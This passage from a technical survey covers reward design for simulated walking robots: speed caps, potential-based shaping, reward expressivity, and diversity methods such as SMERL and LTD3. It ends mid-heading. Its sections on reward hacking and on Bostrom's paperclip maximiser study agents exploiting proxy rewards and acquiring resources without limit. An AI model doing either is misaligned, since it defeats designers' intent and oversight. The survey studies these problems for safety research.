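Setting the bar a percentage below the ordinary agent's return fails when returns are negative, because subtracting a percentage of a negative return raises the bar. In Kumar and colleagues' HalfCheetah-Goal task, the reward is minus the distance to a goal, and their five policies scored between −72.3 and −133.1 in the undisturbed environment. Kumar and colleagues set the bar at the ordinary agent's return minus $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 times that return. If the ordinary agent scored −75, $\varepsilon$ would be −7.5 and the bar would be −67.5, which is higher than the agent's own score. Presumably they used the absolute value of the return, which would put the bar at −82.5.

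A designer also has to decide whether the tolerance applies to the discounted or the undiscounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a capped hopper that falls halfway through a 1,000-step episode loses only about 0.7% of its discounted return, so it would pass a 1% tolerance. Without discounting, the same fall halves the return. Kumar and colleagues define their near-optimal set with discounted returns, but their algorithm uses undiscounted returns to check whether an episode is good enough. The undiscounted check is more sensible for catching late falls.

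### Steady and unsteady gaits

So far each body has moved at a constant speed. Because the cap applies to each step separately, an uneven stride can lower the reward enough to reverse the order of two gaits. Suppose the cap is 2 metres per second and a walker alternates between 0 and 4. Its average speed is 2, so without the cap it beats a walker that moves steadily at 1.5 by 500 points over 1,000 steps. With the cap, it earns 0 on the slow steps and 2 on the fast ones, an average of 1, and loses to the steady walker by 500 points.

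The table compares more gaits under the same cap, counting only the speed term.

| Gait | Average speed | Uncapped reward per step | Capped reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alternating between 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Steady at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swinging smoothly between 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.68 |
| Alternating between 0 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternating between 2 and 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

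The capped term can be written as

$$\min(v, v_{\max}) = v - \max(v - v_{\max},\, 0)$$

so the average capped reward is the average speed minus the average overshoot, meaning the speed in excess of the cap. The walker that alternates between 1 and 2 never overshoots and loses nothing by being uneven. The one that alternates between 0 and 4 overshoots by 2 on half its steps, which costs it 1 point per step on average.

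The underlying property is concavity. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The capped reward has this property, because its graph rises in a straight line and then goes flat. For any concave function, the average of the function's values is at most the function's value at the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Here it means

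$$\text{average of } \min(v, v_{\max}) \;\le\; \min(\text{average } v,\; v_{\max})$$

A perfectly steady gait therefore always earns at least as much as any other gait with the same average speed. The uncapped speed term is linear, so it gives steady and unsteady gaits the same reward if their average speeds are equal.

This works against the purpose of the cap, which was to let more kinds of gait count as solutions. A walker whose speed swings smoothly between 1 and 3 metres per second earns 2.68 out of 3 points per step, including the survival bonus. That is 10.6% below the ceiling, just outside a 10% tolerance, while a perfectly even shuffle at 1.7 metres per second would just fall within it. The first walker's shortfall of 0.32 points per step is more than fifty times the largest possible control cost.

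The walker can avoid the penalty by going faster, and the extra torque barely reduces its reward, so with a cap of 2 its optimal average speed may be 3. Random disturbances have the same effect as regular swings, because a walker that aims for exactly 2 loses reward when a disturbance slows it down and gains nothing when one speeds it up. An agent therefore earns the most reward by aiming somewhat above the cap, unless the control cost is as large as Ant's.

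In practice, the penalty didn't stop agents from learning to hop. Under the cap of 2, Osa and colleagues trained a walker that could hop on one leg or walk on two, and Osa and Harada got the same two gaits from recorded data. The hops were either smooth enough or fast enough to stay mostly above the cap.

The reward uses the distance covered over a whole time step, so the effect of the cap on variations in speed depends on how long the step lasts. Hopper's steps of 0.008 seconds are short enough to register most of the variation within a stride. HalfCheetah's steps last 0.05 seconds, so faster variations average out before the cap applies. Users can change this interval in the software. Lengthening it reduces how much reward jerky movement loses to the cap, but the agent also acts less often, which may make the task harder in other ways.

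Other reward shapes can favour unsteadiness. The bell-shaped kernel that Godin-Dubois and colleagues use for forward speed is concave within about 0.14 metres per second of its target of 0.5, and convex further out. A robot that moves steadily at 0.25 metres per second earns 21% of the speed term's maximum, while one that spends half the time standing still and half moving at 0.5 has the same average speed but earns 50%. If a robot couldn't sustain the target speed, its best policy under this term could be to stop and start.

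### Whether agents reach the cap

If agents never reach the speed cap, it has no effect on what they learn. Researchers call a limit binding when it changes the outcome. The easiest way to test whether the cap is binding is to compare the agents' returns with the highest return it allows.

Kumar and colleagues' best walker averaged well below their cap of 5 metres per second, assuming that it stayed upright for all 200 steps. Their other four walker policies appear to have done so too. If the capped term replaced the original speed term, the maximum return was 1,200 points, and policies that stayed above the cap would all have scored within about a point of it. The five returns range from 793.8 to 894.2, which suggests that the gaits differed in speed and that the slower ones earned less reward.

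The room for variety therefore came from the 10% tolerance. If the ordinary agent scored about as well as the best walker, the tolerance was 89 points. That was enough to allow a gait 0.45 metres per second slower throughout, or 0.22 metres per second slower if the capped term was added to the original one.

The assumption about episode length needs checking, because a walker that fell early could have earned the same total at a higher speed. To score 894 while averaging 5 metres per second, the best walker would have had to fall after about 149 steps if the capped term replaced the old one, or after about 81 if it was added to it. Kumar and colleagues don't give episode lengths, so this is possible, but it would be surprising for the best policy of a fully trained agent to fall that early.

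The walker can also finish faster than its average speed, because it starts from rest and 200 steps last only 1.6 seconds at the standard step length. The table shows what the best score would imply under different assumptions about how the walker picked up speed.

| Reading of the reward | How the walker accelerates | Top speed (m/s) | Time spent above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped term replaces the old one | For half a second, then holds its speed | 4.1 | none |
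| Capped term replaces the old one | Evenly for the whole episode | 8.2 | last 0.6 seconds |
| Capped term added to the old one | Evenly for the whole episode | 3.5 | none |

The cap has much effect only in the middle case, which requires a walker that is still accelerating at 8 metres per second. The first case is more believable, but the published returns are not enough to be certain, because they are totals and the cap applies to single steps.

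Osa and Harada's tasks, which have lower caps, are the opposite case. Their best hopper came within 2% of its ceiling, which required staying at or above the cap for nearly all of the episode.

Researchers can avoid such inference by recording the speed at every step. The current versions of the benchmarks report each reward term separately, so a designer can train an ordinary agent and count the steps on which its speed term exceeds a proposed cap. Some variants, such as the Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* and *MO-Humanoid*, return speed and control cost as two separate rewards, which makes it easy to see how much each contributes.

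### Checks before training

These calculations take a few minutes and need only the formula and the termination rule, plus a log from an ordinary agent for the last one.

1. **Ceiling.** Add up the most that each term can earn in one step and multiply by the length of the episode. Any return above this figure means that the code and the formula differ.
2. **Do-nothing return.** Work out what the agent earns by standing still and, if the episode cannot end early, by lying down. Set the tolerance as a share of the gap between this return and the best one.
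3. **Tie-breakers.** Find the largest difference that each remaining term can make between two behaviours that both satisfy the cap, and include the time taken to get up to speed. Terms much smaller than the tolerance will not decide anything.
4. **Fluctuation.** For each gait that ought to count as a solution, estimate how far its speed swings within a stride. Subtract the average overshoot from the average speed to get its capped reward, and check that the result is still within the tolerance.
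5. **Whether the cap binds.** Count the share of steps on which an ordinary agent exceeds the cap. If the share is close to zero, lower the cap or expect the tolerance to do all the work.

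## What theory says about changing a reward

How a cap affects the five walking robots depends on their bodies and on the constants in their rewards. Other facts about changing a reward hold in any environment. Theorists have worked out which changes leave the optimal behaviour the same, which sets of behaviours a reward can make optimal, and when one reward can replace another.

### Potential-based shaping

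Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn, such as a bonus for keeping its torso upright. This practice is known as reward shaping, and its danger is that the agent may collect the bonus and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids the danger. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

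$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and pays the gain back when it leaves.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that this never changes which policies are optimal. When the extra rewards are discounted and added up, the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the next, and so on. After $T$ steps, all that remains is

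$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded and the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. The other term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the gaps between policies stay the same. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. This holds if "near-optimal" means within a fixed number of points of the best return, but not if it means within a percentage of that return.

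The potential has to be zero after a fall, because otherwise the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ rewards or penalises falling. Without discounting, an episode that stops after 1,000 steps also leaves a remainder that depends on the agent's final pose.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other extra term makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. Their proof considers environments in which the agent might jump from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues show that the result still holds when the designer knows some moves are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the remaining states it reaches next.

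#### Why a cap is not a potential

Capping the speed term is the same as adding $-\max(v - v_{\max}, 0)$ to the original reward. No potential can produce this deduction, as one full stride of a regular gait shows when rewards are not discounted. The benchmarks leave the body's position along the track out of the state by default, so the body ends the stride in the state where it began. A potential-based term must then add up to zero, because it depends only on the first and last states. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the intuition behind the whole theorem in this way, saying that the agent must not gain extra reward by going round in a cycle. The cap's deduction does not add up to zero. A hopper moving at a steady 3 metres per second under a cap of 1 loses 2 points on every step, or 100 points over every 50-step stride.

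Even with discounting, the cap's penalty can't come from a bounded potential. Jenner and colleagues prove that a term comes from one only if any two endless runs from the same starting state collect the same discounted total of it. The cap fails this condition because a hopper that stays below it loses nothing, while one that runs above it keeps losing reward. Adding position to the state doesn't change this. A walker that alternates between 0 and 4 metres per second can start and finish in the same places, at the same times, as one that holds 2, but under a cap of 2 only the alternating walker loses reward.

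So Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover a cap, which is meant to change which policies are optimal, and a designer has to work out the cap's effects for each environment. The theorem is more useful for rewards added after the cap. A potential-based bonus for an upright torso could help a hopper with a capped reward learn to stand, and any gaits that were equally good would remain so. Because such a bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, it couldn't rule out the cheetah that slides along on its back, whereas a direct reward for posture would.

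The theorem also doesn't determine which of several equally good gaits an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values, which are its first guesses at the return from each action in each state. Different first guesses could lead the agent to settle on a different one of these gaits.

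Bonuses for novelty or curiosity, which researchers call intrinsic motivation, are a harder case because they often change as the agent learns. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) warn that these bonuses can change the optimal policies without the designer noticing. The paper extends potential-based shaping to cover them.

#### A test on a running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They compared three versions of the reward, with ten training runs for each. The first used only the basic rewards. The second added direct bonuses for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. The third turned those bonuses into potentials.

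All three learned to run about equally well. The potentials gave slightly higher scores on the basic rewards and slightly faster learning, but their main advantage was that they were easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potentials were far less sensitive to the change than the direct bonuses. Large direct bonuses made the robot run worse in order to earn them, especially the bonus for an upright torso, since a running body naturally sways. The potentials also kept the robot less close to the chosen height. Its body averaged 0.639 metres with the potentials and 0.596 with the direct bonuses.

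The basic rewards alone often produced a gait with the legs turned inward, and both kinds of bonus corrected it. If the theorem applied exactly, the potentials could not have made that gait any less optimal, so they presumably helped training avoid a poor solution. But the theorem didn't quite apply, because Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the correct formula and left the discount factor out of the shaping term. They kept a discount factor of 0.99 for the learning itself. In an endless episode, the extra rewards then add up to

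$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\left(\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \dots\right)$$

This is the usual constant plus a direct bonus at 1% of its weight. The potentials had a weight of 1, compared with 10 for matching the commanded speed, so the remaining direct incentive was tiny.

### Sets of behaviours that no reward can single out

A designer who wants several gaits would ideally write a reward that makes exactly those gaits optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied when such a reward exists. They start from a set of acceptable policies, each of which takes one fixed action in each state. A reward captures the set if every policy in it earns the highest possible return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. The reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They proved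 that for some sets, no such reward exists. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

A circular corridor shows why. The agent steps left or right from cell to cell for ever, with a discount factor below 1. Suppose that some reward makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal from the starting cell. An optimal route must also be optimal from every cell along the way, or the agent could improve it by changing the rest of the route. Always going left takes the agent through every cell, so from any cell $s$ it earns the highest possible return, $V^*(s)$. Always going right does too. If $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the cells on either side of $s$, then

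$$V^*(s) = R(s, \text{left}) + \gamma V^*(s_L) = R(s, \text{right}) + \gamma V^*(s_R)$$

In every cell, the agent can therefore step either way and still get the best return. After $n$ steps in any directions, the discounted rewards collected so far plus $\gamma^n V^*$ of the current cell equal the best possible return from the start. The $\gamma^n V^*$ term goes to zero as $n$ grows, so every mixture of left and right steps is optimal, including pacing back and forth between two cells.

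The proof works only if the two routes share cells. If a maze's left and right corridors meet only at the entrance, a reward can penalise turning back in either corridor.

#### Allowing a tolerance

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, in which acceptable policies can earn different returns within a tolerance, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy. Rewards can then capture some sets of policies that they couldn't before. For example, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the only unacceptable policy is to choose the second action in both. If the other three policies are all optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the unacceptable policy is optimal too. Under the looser requirement, a slightly higher reward for the first action in each state is enough, because the unacceptable policy then earns the least.

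A tolerance doesn't help in the circular corridor, because no reward can place both one-way policies above all the mixtures. If one did, the best policy would be one of those two, say "always left". If "always right" is worse, there is a cell where switching to left would not lower the agent's return from any cell and would raise it from at least one. The resulting policy still goes right in every other cell, so it is a mixture, and it earns at least as much as "always right".

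The equivalent for a walker would be switching gaits in mid-run. Two gaits rarely pass through the same joint angles and velocities, so the walker usually loses some speed for a moment when it switches. Suppose a hopper with a capped reward loses 3 points per switch. Under a 1% tolerance, or 20 points, it could change gait six times in eight seconds and still count as near-optimal. The near-optimal set therefore contains runs that mix gaits as well as the consistent gaits the designer may have wanted.

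#### Testing whether a suitable reward exists

For a small environment, Abel and colleagues give a test that either produces a suitable reward or shows that there isn't one. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$$

where $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. These visit counts don't depend on the reward, so the designer can calculate them first and treat the rewards as unknowns.

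The designer then lists the fringe, which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. A linear program, a standard method for solving linear constraints, searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a lower one, by as large a margin as possible. The rewards have to stay within fixed limits, because otherwise the program could increase the margin indefinitely by scaling them up. If the largest margin is above zero, the program has found a suitable reward, and otherwise none exists.

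Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, with each change improving the policy. A chain of improvements from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through the fringe. If every fringe policy is worse than the acceptable ones, every earlier policy in the chain is worse too.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could capture. The looser version of the test, which allows a tolerance, succeeded more often. Success became rarer as the policies in a set became less alike, so very different gaits may be harder to capture with one reward. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

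The test isn't practical for a simulated hopper, whose joint angles vary continuously. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, takes a different approach to the problem by giving the agent several numbers at each step instead of one. Apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a reward of this kind that characterises it. The benchmark variants that return speed and control cost separately use such a reward, although those two numbers won't necessarily characterise the gaits a designer has in mind.

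### Hackable pairs and simplifications

So far the question has been which policies come out on top. Training often stops short of the best policy, so it also matters how a changed reward ranks the others. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designer cares about, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

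$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. If no such switch exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the return under the proxy never lowers it under the true reward.

A simplification is a stricter relationship. It must turn at least one strict preference between two policies into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference or break an existing tie. A speed cap seems to fit this description, since it is supposed to make all speeds above the limit equal and change nothing else.

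The description is accurate for a narrow set of policies, namely gaits that hold a constant speed and use the same torque. Among these, the capped reward never ranks a slower gait above a faster one, so it is a simplification of the original. Unsteady gaits can break this ordering. The walker that alternates between 0 and 4 metres per second scores higher than a steady 1.5 under the original reward, but lower under a cap of 2. The control cost can also reverse the order of two steady gaits, because it is the only difference between their rewards once both are above the cap.

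Random choices cause reversals even when every gait is steady and the control cost is zero. The table gives the speed reward per step under a cap of 1 for policies that may flip a coin at the start of the episode. It ignores the time it takes to reach full speed.

| Policy | Original reward | Capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady at 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Coin flip between standing still and 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
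| Coin flip between 0.98 and 3 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

Both coin-flipping policies earn more than both steady policies under the original reward, and less under the capped reward. The last policy is within 1% of the best capped return, so looking only at near-optimal policies doesn't remove the reversals.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a set of policies includes all small changes to the action probabilities around some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies includes such changes, and so does the set of policies within any positive tolerance of optimal. Their proof uses the same visit counts as Abel and colleagues' test. If each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, the return rises steadily in a direction determined by the reward. When two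 rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

#### How much a reversal matters

Whether a reversal is harmful depends on the true reward. If the designer wants any gait above 1 metre per second, the benchmark's original reward was never the true one, and reversing some of its rankings does no harm. But Osa and colleagues trained their walkers on a capped reward and tested them on altered bodies with the original reward. The two rewards are a hackable pair, so more training on the capped reward could have lowered scores on the original.

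Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability may be too strict, since two rewards count as hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no agent would ever learn either policy. The researchers suggest that later work could count only large reversals, or weight each one by how likely it is to come up in training.

Dropping a term from a reward carries a similar risk. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a person cares equally about three rooms being clean. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms never ranks a worse result above a better one, but a reward for cleaning only one ranks that room above the other two combined. Roughly, the designer can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail that remains. The HalfCheetah change fails this test, because Osa and colleagues dropped a control cost of up to 0.6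 points per step. The new reward ranks a cheetah that moves at 1 metre per second with full torque above one that moves at 0.9 with almost no torque, although under the original reward the first earns 0.4 per step and the second about 0.9.

#### When the list of behaviours is finite

For a finite list of policies, the result is more hopeful. As long as at least two policies have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is non-trivial and ranks the list differently. The proof changes the reward gradually until two policies are about to switch order. At that point they must tie, and the reward that makes them tie is the partner. If all the policies on the list have different returns, a non-trivial simplification also exists. A designer with five stored gaits could therefore look for a reward that makes two of them tie and leaves the rest in order, but a speed cap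 won't necessarily do this.

Making many behaviours tie is harder. Skalse and colleagues checked every ranking of the four deterministic policies in an environment with two states and two actions. A reward could make two policies tie without affecting the others' order, but making any three tie always made all four tie. This happens because the visit counts in such a small environment lie in a plane, and a linear function that has the same value at three points of a plane, not all on one line, has that value everywhere on the plane. Larger environments have more dimensions and so allow more ties, but each tie still leaves less room for others.

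### Measuring how much a reward has changed

Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns changes that are safe in every environment. A designer usually has only one environment, where more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. A new reward $R_2$ keeps the same optimal policies as $R_1$ if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state for which

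$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

in every state and for every action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state, which may be random, and $\Psi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under the new reward. Optimal actions achieve that return and all others fall short of it, by any amount.

This gives an exact meaning to the idea that a cap doesn't bind. A cap lowers some rewards and raises none, so if no optimal action in any state takes the body above the cap, the optimal actions keep their rewards and no other action's reward rises. The old best returns therefore still satisfy the condition, and the optimal policies don't change. The condition applies to the best possible policy, which may not be the one that training finds. Kumar and colleagues' walkers probably spent most of their time below the cap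 of 5 metres per second, but a perfect walker might well exceed it.

Fewer reward changes preserve the behaviour of agents trained with a bonus for randomness, which many current algorithms use. These agents choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. Their behaviour therefore depends on how much better one action is than another, as well as on how the actions rank, so even doubling every reward changes it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* shows that such a policy stays the same only under potential-based shaping and changes that keep each action's average reward the same.

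Subtracting one reward from another is a poor measure of how much a change affects the ranking of policies, since doubling a reward changes its values a lot without changing the ranking. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances that avoids this problem. The method converts each reward to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, divides the result by its overall size, and measures how far apart the two rewards then are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

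A STARC distance between two rewards provably limits, from above and below, how much return an agent could lose by optimising one when the other was the true reward. EPIC, an earlier distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, has no such guarantee for the same measure of loss. It ignores the environment's dynamics, and as Jenner and colleagues note, it evaluates the rewards even on impossible moves, which can make two rewards look much further apart than they are.

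A toy calculation shows how much the choice of moves matters. If an agent picks a speed $v$ at each step and the state makes no difference, the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the two rewards. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards. The table compares a reward of $v$ with a reward of $\min(v, 1)$.

| Speeds used in the comparison, evenly spread | Correlation | Distance |
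|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The cap is the same in each row, but its measured effect ranges from zero to nearly as large as the difference between unrelated rewards, depending on how fast the designer expects the agent to go. A distance also doesn't distinguish ties the designer wanted from reversals nobody wanted, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that a cap is bad.

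### Capped goals under uncertainty

A cap on total reward removes an agent's incentive to do more only if the agent is certain of reaching the cap. Suppose that a plan either reaches the cap or earns nothing. A plan with a 95% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.95 of the cap, and one with a 99% chance has 0.99, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the 99% plan. Unless the reward includes a penalty for effort, it will make that choice however much more effort the plan takes.

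The capped hopper has the same incentive. If a fall halfway through an episode loses it 1,000 points, cutting the chance of a fall from 5% to 1% gains it 40 points on average, over thirteen times the penalty for running at full torque throughout. Because the walking rewards cap each step but not the total, a hopper in an episode with no time limit could always earn more by staying up longer.

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), applies the argument to a far more capable agent whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, the agent should still assign a small probability to having miscounted. If nothing else matters to it, it has a reason to keep counting and to gather more resources for checking, without limit. The argument depends on the agent reasoning about its own uncertainty, having ways to reduce it, and losing no reward by using them. A walking robot in an eight-second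 simulation has few such options. A penalty for effort would also stop the checking at some point, since going from 99% to 99.9% certainty adds only 0.9% of the maximum reward. But the designer would have to set a penalty for every kind of effort and side effect that mattered.

One response is to replace the maximiser with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, distinguishes a satisficer from an agent with a capped utility, which is still a maximiser. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips would accept a 90% chance that it had made ten, and would have no reason to prefer a 99% chance to a 95% chance.

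Armstrong objects that a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, has no reason to avoid extreme plans. Building a maximiser, or becoming one, would normally achieve at least as much as anything the satisficer could do itself, so it would be good enough whenever any plan was. For an agent that can easily modify itself, it might also be the simplest plan to find. Bostrom likewise sees no reason to expect the first good-enough plan to be modest. A satisficer ranks all such plans equally, just as a capped reward gives all sufficiently fast gaits the same score, so its choice depends on how it searches.

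Quantilizers, which Skalse and colleagues mention as an alternative to maximising a reward, replace that unspecified search with a definite rule. Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often a person would choose it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random, in proportion to those probabilities, from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. If $q$ is 1%, an action that a person would take once in a million times comes up at most once in 10,000. The expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody thought to measure, is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution.

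This answers Armstrong's objection if people almost never build maximisers, but the protection is only as good as the base distribution. It also weakens over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of three steps with $q$ at 1% could make a sequence of actions a million times more likely than it is under the base distribution.

Aspiration-based agents try to hit a target rather than exceed it. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a target range for the expected total of one or more quantities, such as distance covered and energy used. At each step the agent works out which totals are still achievable, chooses actions that keep the target within reach, and adjusts the target for the next state. An agent with a target of 95% for its probability of success has no incentive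 to raise that probability to 99%, because 99% would miss the target.

Usually many actions keep the target within reach, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to favour cautious ones. They need an extra criterion like caution because a target average does little to constrain individual runs. An agent told to cover an average of 8 metres could stand still in half its runs and cover 16 metres in the other half. Their algorithm requires a known, finite environment that never returns to an earlier state, so it can't be applied directly to a walking robot, which returns to the same posture after each stride.

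## Training an agent to find several behaviours and measuring whether it did

A reward that makes several gaits equally good doesn't lead an agent to learn several gaits. An ordinary training run produces one policy, and once that policy has a good gait, finding another equally good one doesn't increase the reward.

Most of the methods below are actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return from each action, assuming the agent then follows its current policy. Further training therefore strengthens whichever gait the agent happened to learn first. If a walker has begun to hop on its left leg, for example, actions that lead into another left-legged hop get high values because the actor can already continue from there, while actions that begin a two-legged stride get low values because the actor would probably stumble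 on the next step.

A designer could repeat the training with different random seeds, but each run takes as much computation as the first, and two runs may produce the same gait. The usual alternative is a latent-conditioned policy, a single network with an extra input $z$, called the latent variable. The agent draws a value of $z$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so the network can learn a different gait for each value.

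A network trained only to maximise return may ignore the extra input $z$, as Osa and colleagues point out, because one good gait for every value of $z$ already earns the maximum. Kumar and colleagues saw nearly this in a navigation task where a point had to cross a square arena from one corner to the opposite one. When they gave six latent values to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the agent's actions, almost every path was the same straight line. That line is the shortest route, so the other paths were only nearly optimal. Kumar and colleagues' method, with a tolerance of 5%, gave each latent value a distinct path.

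### SMERL's bonus for recognisable behaviour

Kumar and colleagues call their method SMERL, for structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning. It adds a third network, a discriminator, which looks at a state and guesses which latent value the agent is using. The agent earns a bonus for visiting states that make the guess easy:

$$\tilde r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true latent value, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that value. With five equally likely values, $p(z)$ is 0.2. The bonus is then 0 if $q(z \mid s)$ is also 0.2, which is no better than chance, 0.92 if it is 0.5, and 1.61 if it is 1.

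The average of this bonus over many states estimates a lower bound on the mutual information between states and latent values, which measures how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about $z$. The mutual information is zero if all the latent values produce the same behaviour.

The bonus alone would reward any recognisable behaviour, including five different ways of falling over. SMERL therefore pays it only when the agent's return is close to the best known return:

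$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = \begin{cases} r + \alpha\,\tilde r & \text{if the return is at least } R_{\text{SAC}} - \varepsilon \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{SAC}}$ is the return of an ordinary SAC agent trained first. For the walking tasks, $\varepsilon$ is 10% of that return and the weight $\alpha$ is 10.

With that weight, the full bonus is worth about 16 points per step, and the best walker earned about 4.5 per step from the task. Over a 200-step episode, an easily recognised walker could collect more than 3,200 bonus points on top of a task return of about 900. Without the bar, the bonus would overwhelm the task reward. The bar gives the agent a strong incentive to walk well enough to clear it, but little reason to improve its gait further if that would make it harder to recognise.

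The bonus also stops growing once the discriminator is certain. If a slight lean of the torso is enough to identify $z$, five nearly identical gaits can earn the full bonus. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) points out that the discriminator objective is also a convex function of how often a policy visits each state, so training can get stuck at a local maximum. The amount of diversity can therefore depend on where training starts, although the paper notes that randomness in training may reduce the problem in practice.

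### LTD3 and information in the actions

Osa and colleagues' method, latent-conditioned TD3 (LTD3), builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. LTD3's discriminator takes both the state and the action as input.

The motivating example is a small environment with two actions in every state and a reward for reaching either of two particular states. Two different optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies, so a discriminator that sees only the state can't tell which policy is running, but one that also sees the action can. The same is true of the circular corridor discussed earlier, where an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right spend equal time in every cell, but a single step is enough to tell them apart.

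Walking differs from this example, because two gaits usually pass through different joint angles and velocities. Osa and colleagues acknowledge that the better choice depends on the task. If the agents are supposed to differ in where they walk, the state already contains the necessary information.

Including the action also lets LTD3 use the discriminator's output without training a critic to predict it. In SMERL, the next state comes from the simulator, and the algorithm cannot calculate how a change in torque would affect it. SMERL therefore has to treat the discriminator's output as a reward bonus, which the critic must learn to predict, and the critic's errors bias the training. In LTD3, the action comes directly from the actor, so the algorithm can calculate how to adjust each torque to make $z$ easier to identify.

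LTD3 sets no threshold for the return, so it needs no preliminary SAC run. It weights recorded steps by the critic's estimate of their value, so that diversity counts for more in good behaviour. The weights are limited to between 0.7 and 1.3, so a poor action still gets more than half the weight of a good one. Taken literally, the printed formula would give at least 255 of the 256 steps in each batch the same weight, because it scales the weights to add up to 1 and then raises any below 0.7 to 0.7. The code may rescale the weights before applying the limits.

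The balance between return and diversity depends more on how often the algorithm updates the actor for each. It updates the actor for return every second step and for diversity every fourth. Osa and colleagues found that more frequent diversity updates produced more varied behaviour but a lower average return.

### DOMiNO's constraint

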